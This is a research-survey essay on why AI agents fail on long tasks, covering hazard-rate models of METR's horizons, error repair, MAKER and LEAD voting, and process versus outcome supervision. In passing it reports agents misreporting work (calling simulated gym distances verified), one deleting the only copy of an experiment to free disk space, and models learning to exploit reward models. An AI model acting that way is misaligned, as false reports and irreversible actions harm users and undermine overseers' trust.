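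Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. At that value, doubling the length of a task lowers the hazard rate by about a quarter. Ord changed his mind because the difference from 1 was statistically significant for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable parameter always fits at least as well. Newer models had much the same *k* as older ones, and they improved through changes in λ that lowered the hazard rate at all task lengths. For people, *k* was about 0.37.

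The formula gives these success rates for tasks of different lengths:

| Length of task | *k* = 1 (half-life) | *k* = 0.6 (agents) | *k* = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Agents do better than they would if they had a half-life on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. People differ in the same way from agents with the same 50% horizon, doing better on the longer tasks and worse on the shorter ones.

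METR's logistic curve had always implied a falling hazard rate. When β is 1, which is roughly its value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the hazard rate at time *t* is 1/(*h* + *t*), so it halves between the start of a task and the 50% horizon, *h*. Claude Opus 4.6 fits a half-life less well. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours, so Ord's formula would put its 80% horizon at nearly four hours, but METR's figure is a little over one.

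### The 99% horizon

Many jobs need an agent that almost never fails, so the 99% horizon matters more for them than the 50% one. Nobody knows even roughly how long the 99% horizon is. Ord reports that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the data almost equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, yet the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. METR also found that the two curves predict results about equally well on groups of tasks left out of the fitting.

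The curves agree where there are plenty of both successes and failures, and diverge where almost every attempt succeeds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one directly would take a large number of very short tasks, enough to detect one failure in a hundred, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Any 99% figure therefore comes from extending a curve, and a small difference in the curve's slope changes the figure a lot. In the logistic formula, the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon *h* multiplied by (1/99)^(1/β), so it is 1/99 of *h* if β is 1 and about 1/460 of *h* if β is 0.75.

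The slope in turn depends on a few failures on tasks that should be very easy, which make the logistic curve shallower. In one experiment, METR counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

The Weibull curve is also unrealistic at this extreme. With a *k* of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, it puts people's 99% horizon at about a twentieth of a second, which is too short for any task. Both formulas assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. If an agent fails 2% of tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading the instructions, it has no 99% horizon.

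### Easy and hard tasks in one pool

METR records whether an attempt passed, and the analysis doesn't use when a failed attempt went wrong. Hamilton and Ord inferred the falling hazard rate by comparing shorter tasks with different, longer ones. The title of Ord's retraction therefore goes beyond the data. Success declines more slowly with task length than a constant rate predicts, but no one has observed an agent becoming less likely to fail as it works.

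Suppose half of all tasks are easy, so that an agent survives each unit of work with a probability of 95%, and the other half are hard, with a probability of 50%. The hazard rate is constant in both groups, at 5% and 50%. An observer who pools the tasks sees this:

| Length in units | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Pooled success | Pooled hazard rate in the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
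| 1 | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 90% | 25% | 57.6% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 86% | 12.5% | 49.1% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 5.1% |

The pooled rate falls because the hard tasks drop out first. They are half of all tasks at the start, but only 34% of those still running after one unit and 22% after two. The pooled rate ends up close to 5%, the rate for easy tasks, though the agent has not improved on either kind of task. A Weibull curve through the results for one and three units has a *k* of 0.72, so this crude mixture accounts for most of the gap between the *k* of 1 that a constant half-life implies and Hamilton's 0.6.

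The pooled hazard rate can fall even when the rate within each group rises. If the rate in both groups grew by a tenth with each unit, from 5% to 5.5% to 6.05% on the easy tasks and from 50% to 55% to 60.5% on the hard ones, the pooled rate would still fall, from 27.5% to 22.6% to 17.0%. So errors could accelerate within every one of METR's tasks while the pooled curve flattened. The results for agents therefore don't conflict with the steepening curves of Hou and colleagues, whose problems at each length were all of one kind, which left little room for this effect.

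Ord had raised the possibility of mixed difficulty in a 2025 footnote, and there is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon as METR first measured it, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on each task, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks, instead of about two thirds.

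Nguyen and Fithian examined METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks and found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. Some agreement is inevitable, since most models always pass the easiest tasks and always fail the hardest. But the figure would be about 60% if a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human and attempts were independent. Giving each task its own difficulty improved the fit of their statistical model, but they still had to allow for a link between one agent's attempts at the same task, so part of what makes a task hard is specific to the agent.

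Tasks therefore do vary in difficulty, and this variation lowers the pooled hazard rate. How much of the fall it explains is unknown, because each task has only one length, so its results can't show how an agent would do on a longer version of the same work. Separating the effects of difficulty and length would require sets of tasks that get longer without getting harder per step.

### Other reasons for the fall

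Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the set are probably shorter than their labels, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. If a task labelled 16 hours really takes six, an agent that completes it seems able to handle longer tasks than it can. METR tried to remove this noise statistically from the results for Claude Opus 4.6. In the Weibull version, the 50% horizon fell by 39% and the 80% horizon rose by 9%, which implies that *k* rose from about 0.5 to about 0.65. The correction is very uncertain, but on these figures noise explains only part of the departure from a half-life.

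Human time may also be a poor unit for what agents do. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. The hazard rate between 2 and 30 minutes therefore looks very low. Agents can often write a program in one go that a person would build in stages, so a task that takes a person twice as long doesn't necessarily give an agent twice as many chances to fail.

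A more encouraging possibility is that agents recover from mistakes. The models that shifted letters had no tools and no sign that they had gone wrong, whereas an agent that runs its code sees the error message and can try again. Such feedback would lower the rate of fatal errors at every task length, but the rate would fall as tasks get longer only if feedback helped more on long tasks than on short ones. This is plausible, because an agent looking up a fact has little to check its answer against, while METR's typical multi-hour task is a debugging job in which each fix reveals the next problem.

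People's lower *k* (0.37, compared with 0.6 for agents) may be due as much to differences in ability between people as to any skill at correcting earlier mistakes, which Ord suggested as a possible explanation in 2025. The human curve combines strong and weak workers, which flattens it just as pooling easy and hard tasks does, whereas each agent's curve comes from a single model.

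## Can errors be caught before they spoil the result?

A system can catch nearly all of its errors if the work divides into small steps, repeated attempts rarely make the same mistake, and each step is easy to check. Under these conditions, a small language model made more than a million consecutive puzzle moves without an error in 2025. Agents doing more open-ended work are much worse at repairing their mistakes.

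### Adding repair to the product rule

The product rule treats the first mistake as final. Suppose instead that a run is always in one of two states, correct or wrong. At each step, a correct run goes wrong with probability *e*, and a wrong run returns to the correct state with probability *r*. In the long run, the two flows balance. The share of correct states times *e* equals the share of wrong states times *r*, which gives

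long-run share of correct states = *r* / (*e* + *r*)

If each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error (*e*) and a 10% chance of repairing an existing one (*r*), the chance of being in the correct state falls to 92% after 20 steps and then levels off at 91%. Making the task longer than that adds almost no risk. If errors can't be repaired, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is 0.004%.

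The 91% is the chance that the work is correct when the run stops, even if mistakes were made and fixed along the way. It suits a task like writing a program, where only the final version counts. The figure assumes that every mistake can be repaired. If one mistake in ten were permanent, success over 1,000 steps would be about 37%, and it would keep falling exponentially on longer tasks.

Miranda proposed in May 2026 to test this two-state model against *p*ⁿ. The test would pair a language model with a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical proof, so that the language model can go back and retry after a rejection. He argues that if the two-state model fits the success rates better, researchers should compare language models with and without a checker instead of abandoning autoregressive generation. He has not reported results.

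### How often agents recover

There are measurements of something close to *e* and *r* for AI agents. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. For the first two areas they had a label, correct or incorrect, for every step:

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
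|---|---|---|
| Chance that a step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance that a step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run share of correct steps in the two-state model | 95% | 89% |
| Runs that solve the task despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

The third row comes from putting the first two into the formula, with *r* as the chance that a correct step follows a wrong one. It describes steps rather than tasks, which makes it look more encouraging than it is. The labels judge each step on what the agent knew at the time, so an agent can take a series of sensible steps based on a false belief. In 84% of the failed runs in these two areas, the last step was correct by this standard. Across all the runs with a first mistake, only 30.5% solved the task.

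Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between software and computer-use agents to feedback. The software agents failed to notice their first mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message often exposed it. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but couldn't fix it. This explanation is plausible, though the two groups also had different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty.

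Silent errors matter disproportionately because they are less likely to be repaired. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) therefore treats visible errors, which the software catches, and silent errors, which it misses, as separate states, each with its own repair rate. Suppose that 1% of steps go wrong, half of them visibly and half silently, and that each further step repairs a visible error 50% of the time and a silent one 2% of the time. The run is then in the correct state 79% of the time, and silent errors account for 96% of the time it spends in a wrong one. Repairing every visible error immediately would increase the time in the correct state by less than one percentage point.

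Agents also overlook evidence they already have. Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but an agent acted on it in only 7 of those. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error. These figures are a poor guide to how often agents recover in general, because runs with a working repair would mostly have succeeded and been left out of the sample. No human has checked the annotations.

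Asking another model to find the mistake is not yet a good substitute for a test. Rahman and colleagues gave the runs to six strong models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and even the best found the first mistake in only 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. A much smaller model they trained for the job did better. When it chose among several complete attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, finds that self-correction works better with an outside check. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which would make unaided self-correction less useful as models improve.

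### MAKER and the million moves

The most striking success uses a task that suits error correction almost perfectly. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that made every one of them correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write out long reasoning before it answers.

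MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. It calls the model for a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.
2. The model replies with a move and the position that results. MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again.
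3. It collects replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the position match.
4. It passes the winning position to a new call, which sees none of the earlier reasoning.

The last point prevents self-conditioning, since the model's input never includes a history of its own mistakes. It would also make any accepted error permanent, so the accuracy of the result depends almost entirely on the vote.

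Let *p* be the chance that a single reply is correct, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies agree with one another. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer *k* ahead, and swap the correct and wrong votes. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and its probability differs by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ, because *k* surplus votes have changed sides. This holds for every such sequence, so

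chance that the vote picks the correct answer = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error:

| Required lead *k* | Expected errors at *p* = 0.99 | Success at *p* = 0.99 | Expected errors at *p* = 0.999 | Success at *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 10,486 | 0% | 1,049 | 0% |
| 2 | 107 | 0% | 1.05 | 35% |
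| 3 | 1.08 | 34% | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | below 0.00001 | over 99.99% |

At 99% accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote cuts errors about 99-fold and adds about one call per move. The number of votes needed per move therefore grows only logarithmically with the task's length.

In Meyerson and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 mini made on the order of one error per thousand moves when its replies were short, and the error rate did not rise as they added disks. They aimed for a 95% chance of finishing, which by their calculation required a lead of three. By the same formula, that target and lead imply an error rate of between 0.02% and 0.36% per move. The run needed at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made fewer errors but would have cost thousands of dollars more. Meyerson and colleagues report one full run, so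 the 95% success rate is calculated, not measured.

Giving each call only one move is important because votes must match exactly. If a call made 100 moves at 99% accuracy each, correct replies would still match, but fewer would be correct from start to finish, and the wrong ones would differ from one another. By the paper's formula, a usable vote would cost 2.7 times as much per move. With 1,000 moves per call, it would cost about 23,000 times as much.

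Discarding bad replies reduced the overlap between errors more than it reduced the average error rate. Accuracy fell to around 90% on replies longer than about 700 tokens, but such replies were rare. If errors had been independent, only one or two moves in the whole run would have had a wrong answer in both of their first two votes. The count was much higher than that when the software accepted long replies and repaired broken formatting, and lower when it discarded them. One move still took 18 votes. In the wrong replies that the paper reproduces for that move, the model had read the disks on one peg in the wrong order. The wrong votes were split between two answers that gave the same move but different resulting positions.

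A few lines of code would also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They supplied the plan because they were testing whether a model can carry it out reliably. They have started to extend the method to tasks where the model has to find the steps itself, with promising results on multiplying five- and six-digit numbers. It is still unclear whether most valuable work can be divided this finely. Designing an experiment or deciding what a customer wants may not involve small steps with a single right answer, which the voting relies on.

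### When every sample makes the same mistake

Voting helps only if the correct answer is the most common one. If a model gets a particular step right 40% of the time and its wrong replies all agree, collecting more votes makes the result worse. Under the formula, the vote has a 23% chance of being right with a required lead of three, and under 2% with a lead of ten.

Average accuracy can hide this problem. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models it as a shared failure that occasionally affects all the voters at once. If nine voters are each wrong 10% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is wrong in 0.09% of cases. But if one question in a hundred makes each voter 90% likely to be wrong, the majority is wrong in about 1.1% of cases, and adding voters cannot bring that below 1%.

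Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In it, *n* red pieces and *n* blue pieces, in a row with one empty cell between the colours, have to swap sides. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 195 for 13 pieces a side. As in MAKER, the prompt gave the strategy. The models almost never made an error on most moves, but on a few the error rate was above 50%, and different models had trouble with different moves. Usually the model miscounted a long row of identical pieces, so the new position had one piece too few or too many. Voting on single moves could not correct these errors. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move.

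The LEAD method uses the context of several moves to get past the hard ones. It first samples several independent answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, it has the model write out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, and the remaining sequences vote on the next move until one answer leads by three votes.

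Starting earlier helps because the difficulty of a move depends on where the model begins. On GPT-5.2's hardest move with 15 pieces a side, the model was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. The success rates over 50 runs were:

| Model and pieces per side | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
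| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B, 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B, 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

LEAD outperformed plain voting in every setting Pushkin and Abbé tested where voting failed, though it did worse than voting in one easier setting. Combining sequences from different starting points mattered most. With 13 pieces a side, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of attempts using the full method, 52% without discarding inconsistent sequences, 28% without the look-ahead, and none without combining sequences. LEAD used about 7 million tokens per attempt in this setting, compared with 1.5 million for voting and 460,000 for single moves. For GPT-5.2 with 17 pieces a side it used 43.5 million, partly because Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first-round answers to 70 to prevent unanimous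 votes for wrong moves.

LEAD does not undo an error once it has accepted one, because it discards every sequence that contradicts the accepted moves, although Pushkin and Abbé describe it as a cure for the lack of recovery in step-by-step systems. In the two-state model, both LEAD and MAKER make *e* very small and leave *r* at zero.

A simpler remedy might have worked on this puzzle, with code counting the pieces and rejecting any position with the wrong number. MAKER's format check did this for disks, rejecting a position if any of the 20 was missing or appeared twice. The voting system that Pushkin and Abbé used for comparison had no such check, so their results may understate how well voting can work. They doubt that discarding suspicious replies would fix errors a model makes consistently, but a counting program would catch a wrong number of pieces even in a reply that looked normal.

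### How accurate a check has to be

Suppose a system checks each intermediate result, keeps the first one that passes, and builds the next step on it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* proves how accurate the accepted results must be. If a task has *N* steps and may fail with probability δ at most, a limited number of retries can guarantee this only if the share of accepted results that are wrong is below

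1 − (1 − δ)^(1/*N*)

which is close to δ/*N*. For 95% reliability, this is about 0.05% over 100 steps and 0.005% over 1,000. The limit is for the worst case, in which nothing later repairs a bad result.

Extra retries make it less likely that the system runs out of attempts, but they don't change the proportion of wrong results among those that pass the check. If 90% of a model's results are right, and the check passes 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, then about 0.6% of accepted results are wrong. A 100-step task would then succeed at most 56% of the time, however many retries the system allowed. If the check passed only 0.1% of wrong results, the limit would be 99%.

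With a good enough check, retrying failed steps takes few extra attempts. The paper gives a hypothetical 100-step task in which the check rejects half of all attempts and 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the task succeeds more than 95% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average, out of a possible 1,200. These guarantees assume that retries are independent, and the paper's experiments do not test them.

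The experiments show how much the value of retrying varies. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 at the first attempt, and 98% at least once in 32 attempts. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, it never produced a right answer in 32 attempts, so even a perfect check would not have helped.

The check must also cover everything that later steps use. A system that verifies only the answer but also passes on the reasoning may pass on a mistake in the reasoning. Similarly, returning to a saved state doesn't remove an error that the state already contains. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state from just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

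Some actions cannot be repaired this way. An agent that returns to an earlier state may send a payment twice, because restoring its memory does not reverse the first payment. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible. In one run that counted as a success, the agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space.

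## Does training on individual steps make long answers more reliable?

Labels on individual steps give a model more to learn from on a long task, and they produce better judges of finished work. There is weaker evidence that they reduce the errors a model makes when it writes a long answer. Step labels are expensive and sometimes wrong, and a model can learn to exploit whatever assigns them. Developers increasingly train on whether the final result passes an automatic check, which is cheaper.

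Outcome supervision trains a model on its final result, and process supervision trains it on whether each step is right. Both often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

### One reward in 800 attempts

Suppose a task has 30 steps, the model gets each one right 80% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.8³⁰, or 0.12%, so about one attempt in 800 earns a reward. The other attempts all score zero, although about 24 of the 30 steps in each are right. The zero counts equally against the right and wrong steps, so the model gets no information about which to change.

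Learning is therefore slow at first, then speeds up. Suppose each success removes 0.5% of the model's remaining errors per step, and failures teach it nothing. The third column below shows the number of attempts needed to reach each level of accuracy. The fourth shows the number needed if labels on the steps make every attempt teach the model as much as a success.

| Step accuracy | Task success over 30 steps | Attempts, learning from successes only | Attempts, learning from every attempt |
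|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0.8% | 20,400 | 58 |
| 90% | 4% | 25,100 | 139 |
| 95% | 21% | 26,600 | 277 |
| 99% | 74% | 27,300 | 599 |

With outcome supervision, the task success rate would stay almost flat for 25,000 attempts and then climb from 4% to 74% in the next 2,200. Step accuracy improves throughout, and it improves faster over time because each gain leads to more successes, which speed up further gains. Someone who watched only the success rate might stop training during the plateau.

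These figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not come from a real training run. Real training usually mixes short and long problems, so some rewards arrive early. The fourth column also overstates the benefit of process supervision, because at 80% accuracy per step an attempt contains only about four correct steps before its first mistake, and labelling often stops there.

Step labels can also guide the model to a correct answer. Suppose the model writes eight candidates for each step of a 30-step task, and a perfect judge picks a correct one whenever there is one. The model would almost always finish the task correctly after writing 240 candidate steps. Without the judge, it would have to write about 24,000 steps to succeed once by luck.

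### How a process reward model works

People cannot judge every step of every attempt during training, so developers train a second language model, called a *reward model*, to score solutions. An *outcome reward model* learns from solutions whose final answers are known to be right or wrong, and a *process reward model* learns from solutions in which someone has graded the individual steps.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a process reward model, built at OpenAI, that estimates after each line the probability that the line is correct. The model multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution, again using the product rule, this time to estimate the chance that every step is right. Multiplying penalises longer solutions. Thirty steps at 98% each give a score of 55%, and so does a five-step solution with four steps at 98% and a doubtful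 one at 60%.

The score has two uses. The model that writes the solutions, which Lightman and colleagues call the generator, can produce many and submit the one with the highest score. This is a form of run-time checking and doesn't change the generator. The score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes how the generator writes.

### Wrong steps behind right answers

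*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with whole-number answers.

For outcome supervision, the researchers showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. For each model, they counted wrong final answers and had people check the reasoning in 200 solutions with the right final answer.

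| Training | How the final solution was chosen from 96 | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
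| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have nearly the same rate of wrong answers, though the final-answer method used one to four tokens of human-provided text per problem and the other used hundreds. The methods differ in the quality of their reasoning. In one solution, the model trained on final answers correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reached the right total of 12. Rewarding the final answer reinforces that nonsensical sentence along with the rest of the solution.

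The reasoning figures are noisy. The error rate for the model in the first row is 8% if a step counts as wrong only when both human raters objected to it, and 32% if one objection is enough, so the gaps between the last few rows mean little.

Uesato and colleagues were surprised that their outcome reward model, trained only on final answers, agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the whole answer. When they used this model for reinforcement learning, in place of a direct check of final answers, the share of right answers reached through wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because in mathematics a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

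The problems were also short. The solutions that people labelled averaged about six steps, and at 80% accuracy per step, a six-step attempt succeeds 26% of the time. Outcome supervision isn't at much of a disadvantage at that length, so the study provides little evidence about tasks with 30 or 300 steps.

### 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4, on harder problems from the MATH dataset, and collected about 80 times as many step labels. People marked each line of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

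To save effort, the researchers mostly had people label solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that choosing solutions at random would take 2.6 times as many labels to get the same result.

For each of 500 test problems, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions, and each method picked one. Lightman and colleagues report that the process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4% and a majority vote for 69.6%. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

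The two reward models had been trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on smaller models. They used the large process reward model to label the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. Training on the step labels produced a better reward model at every quantity of data.

This is good evidence that step labels train better judges. But Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the generator, so its step accuracy did not change. The gain came from generating up to 1,860 solutions and choosing well among them, which takes a lot of computation for an answer needed only once.

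### Writing out the steps in the training data

Process supervision does not need a judge if the training examples already contain correct steps. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this on three-digit addition in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, using a 10.6-million-parameter model trained from scratch.

With sums written in the ordinary way, accuracy levelled off at just over 85%, even with 10,000 examples. The first digit of a sum, which the model had to write first, can depend on every digit to its right. When the examples gave the answer's digits in reverse order, each digit depended only on two digits and a carry. Accuracy then rose abruptly from almost zero to nearly perfect between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

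The model learned from fewer examples when they included the intermediate steps. With each digit and carry written out, it reached 100% accuracy after 2,000 examples, less than half as many as it needed with the reversed format. With a more detailed account of every step, 1,000 were enough. Accuracy therefore jumped at a smaller training set size, and the whole increase still happened within the first 1,000 examples. The written steps did not necessarily save computation, because each example was longer.

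This jump occurs as the number of training examples grows, not the size of the model, so it is not emergence in the sense of Wei and colleagues. It may also be more than an effect of scoring. Lee and colleagues note that a table of all possible sums has a very simple structure, and that a standard algorithm for filling in such tables switches sharply from failing to succeeding once enough entries are known. On two-digit addition, the algorithm and the language model both reached this threshold at about 1,500 examples. The analogy is incomplete, because the language model could also add numbers absent from its training data, which the algorithm cannot do.

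The choice of steps mattered too. For subtraction, one format began by determining which number was larger, and another subtracted digit by digit and fixed the sign at the end. The first did much worse, and most of its failures came from the opening comparison, so writing out a step helps only if the step is easy.

None of this made the models reliable on problems longer than those they had trained on, though they were accurate at the lengths in their training data. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a mapping for particular lengths rather than a general procedure for adding.

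### How much data each kind of supervision needs

Theorists have since asked whether seeing the individual steps reduces the amount of data a model needs as tasks get longer. It depends on what the model already has.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies how many examples a learner needs to work out the rule an expert uses to choose each next token. If the examples contain the expert's whole chain of tokens, the number needed does not grow with the length of the chain. If they contain only the last token, the number can grow at almost any rate between not at all and in proportion to the length, depending on the family of possible rules. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for learners that receive their examples one at a time.

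Even growth in proportion to length is much milder than the one-in-800 calculation implies, because Hanneke and colleagues' learner receives the right final answer with every example. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a right answer by chance before it can learn from it.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, come closer to that case. They compare learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts when every step has a reward and when only the total reward is known, and prove that totals are almost as good. With only totals, the learner finds step scores that add up to them, then trains as though those scores were real labels. By their bound, doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of attempts needed by at most about eight, so that number grows at most polynomially with length, not exponentially.

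The proof requires the recorded attempts to cover the situations that a better model would reach. This is hard to achieve with a language model, because its situation at each step is all the text so far. If recorded attempts at a 30-step task succeed once in 800 times, a perfect model reaches the correct last step 800 times as often as the records do, and the amount of data needed grows by the same factor. Labelling the steps in the same records would not remove this difficulty. Labels help more when the model can make new attempts and use the labels to stay on a correct path.

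*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds a larger advantage for process supervision. If no step in a chain of *n* steps is redundant, outcome supervision needs roughly *n* / ln *n* times as many labelled examples, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. This is consistent with the result of Jia and colleagues, because the paper counts examples under different assumptions and an increase of this size is within the polynomial factor they allow.

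### Why outcome rewards won ground

DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, showed that a model can learn to reason from outcome rewards. Jia and colleagues cite this result, along with methods that derive step labels automatically from outcomes, as signs that process supervision may lack the fundamental advantage researchers had assumed.

One reason to prefer training on outcomes is that a program can compare a final answer with the correct one, or run code against its tests, at almost no cost. Another is that the check is not a learned model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that automatic checks of results removed the opacity of learned reward models and made rewards harder to game, and that process reward models bring both problems back at the level of steps. It proposes programmed checks on the steps instead, which need no labels but work only where a program can define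 a valid step.

The sparse-reward problem also shrank as models improved. At 97% accuracy per step, a 30-step attempt succeeds 40% of the time, so a model has plenty of successes to learn from. The problem returns on longer tasks, since at the same accuracy a 300-step attempt succeeds about once in 9,300 tries.

Some recent methods try to derive step-level feedback from the final reward. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) cuts each answer into segments and divides the reward among them according to how strongly the end of the answer attends to each. When the model is unusually uncertain about a segment, the system erases it and has the model write it again. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 51.3% on the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 45.8% for GRPO, a standard outcome-based method, and 50.8% for the best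 rival method. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was the same as with GRPO, 73.3%, so the training made the model more consistent without extending what it could solve. Erasing uncertain segments cannot catch mistakes that a model makes confidently.

### Labels that mark good steps as bad

Researchers still use process reward models and have extended them beyond mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) evaluates the steps of biology laboratory protocols, and *PRO-Step* (2026) evaluates answers that draw on retrieved documents, where each step must be logical and supported by the evidence.

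Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many of these models learn from automatic labels. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), a common method has a model complete a partial solution many times and rates the latest step by how often the completions reach the right answer.

On long tasks this method has the same weakness as outcome supervision. If a step is correct and 20 steps remain, each with 80% accuracy, only about 1% of completions will succeed. With 16 completions, the chance that all of them fail is 83%, so the method would usually give the correct step the lowest possible rating. It can also rate an incorrect step too highly when a completion corrects the error.

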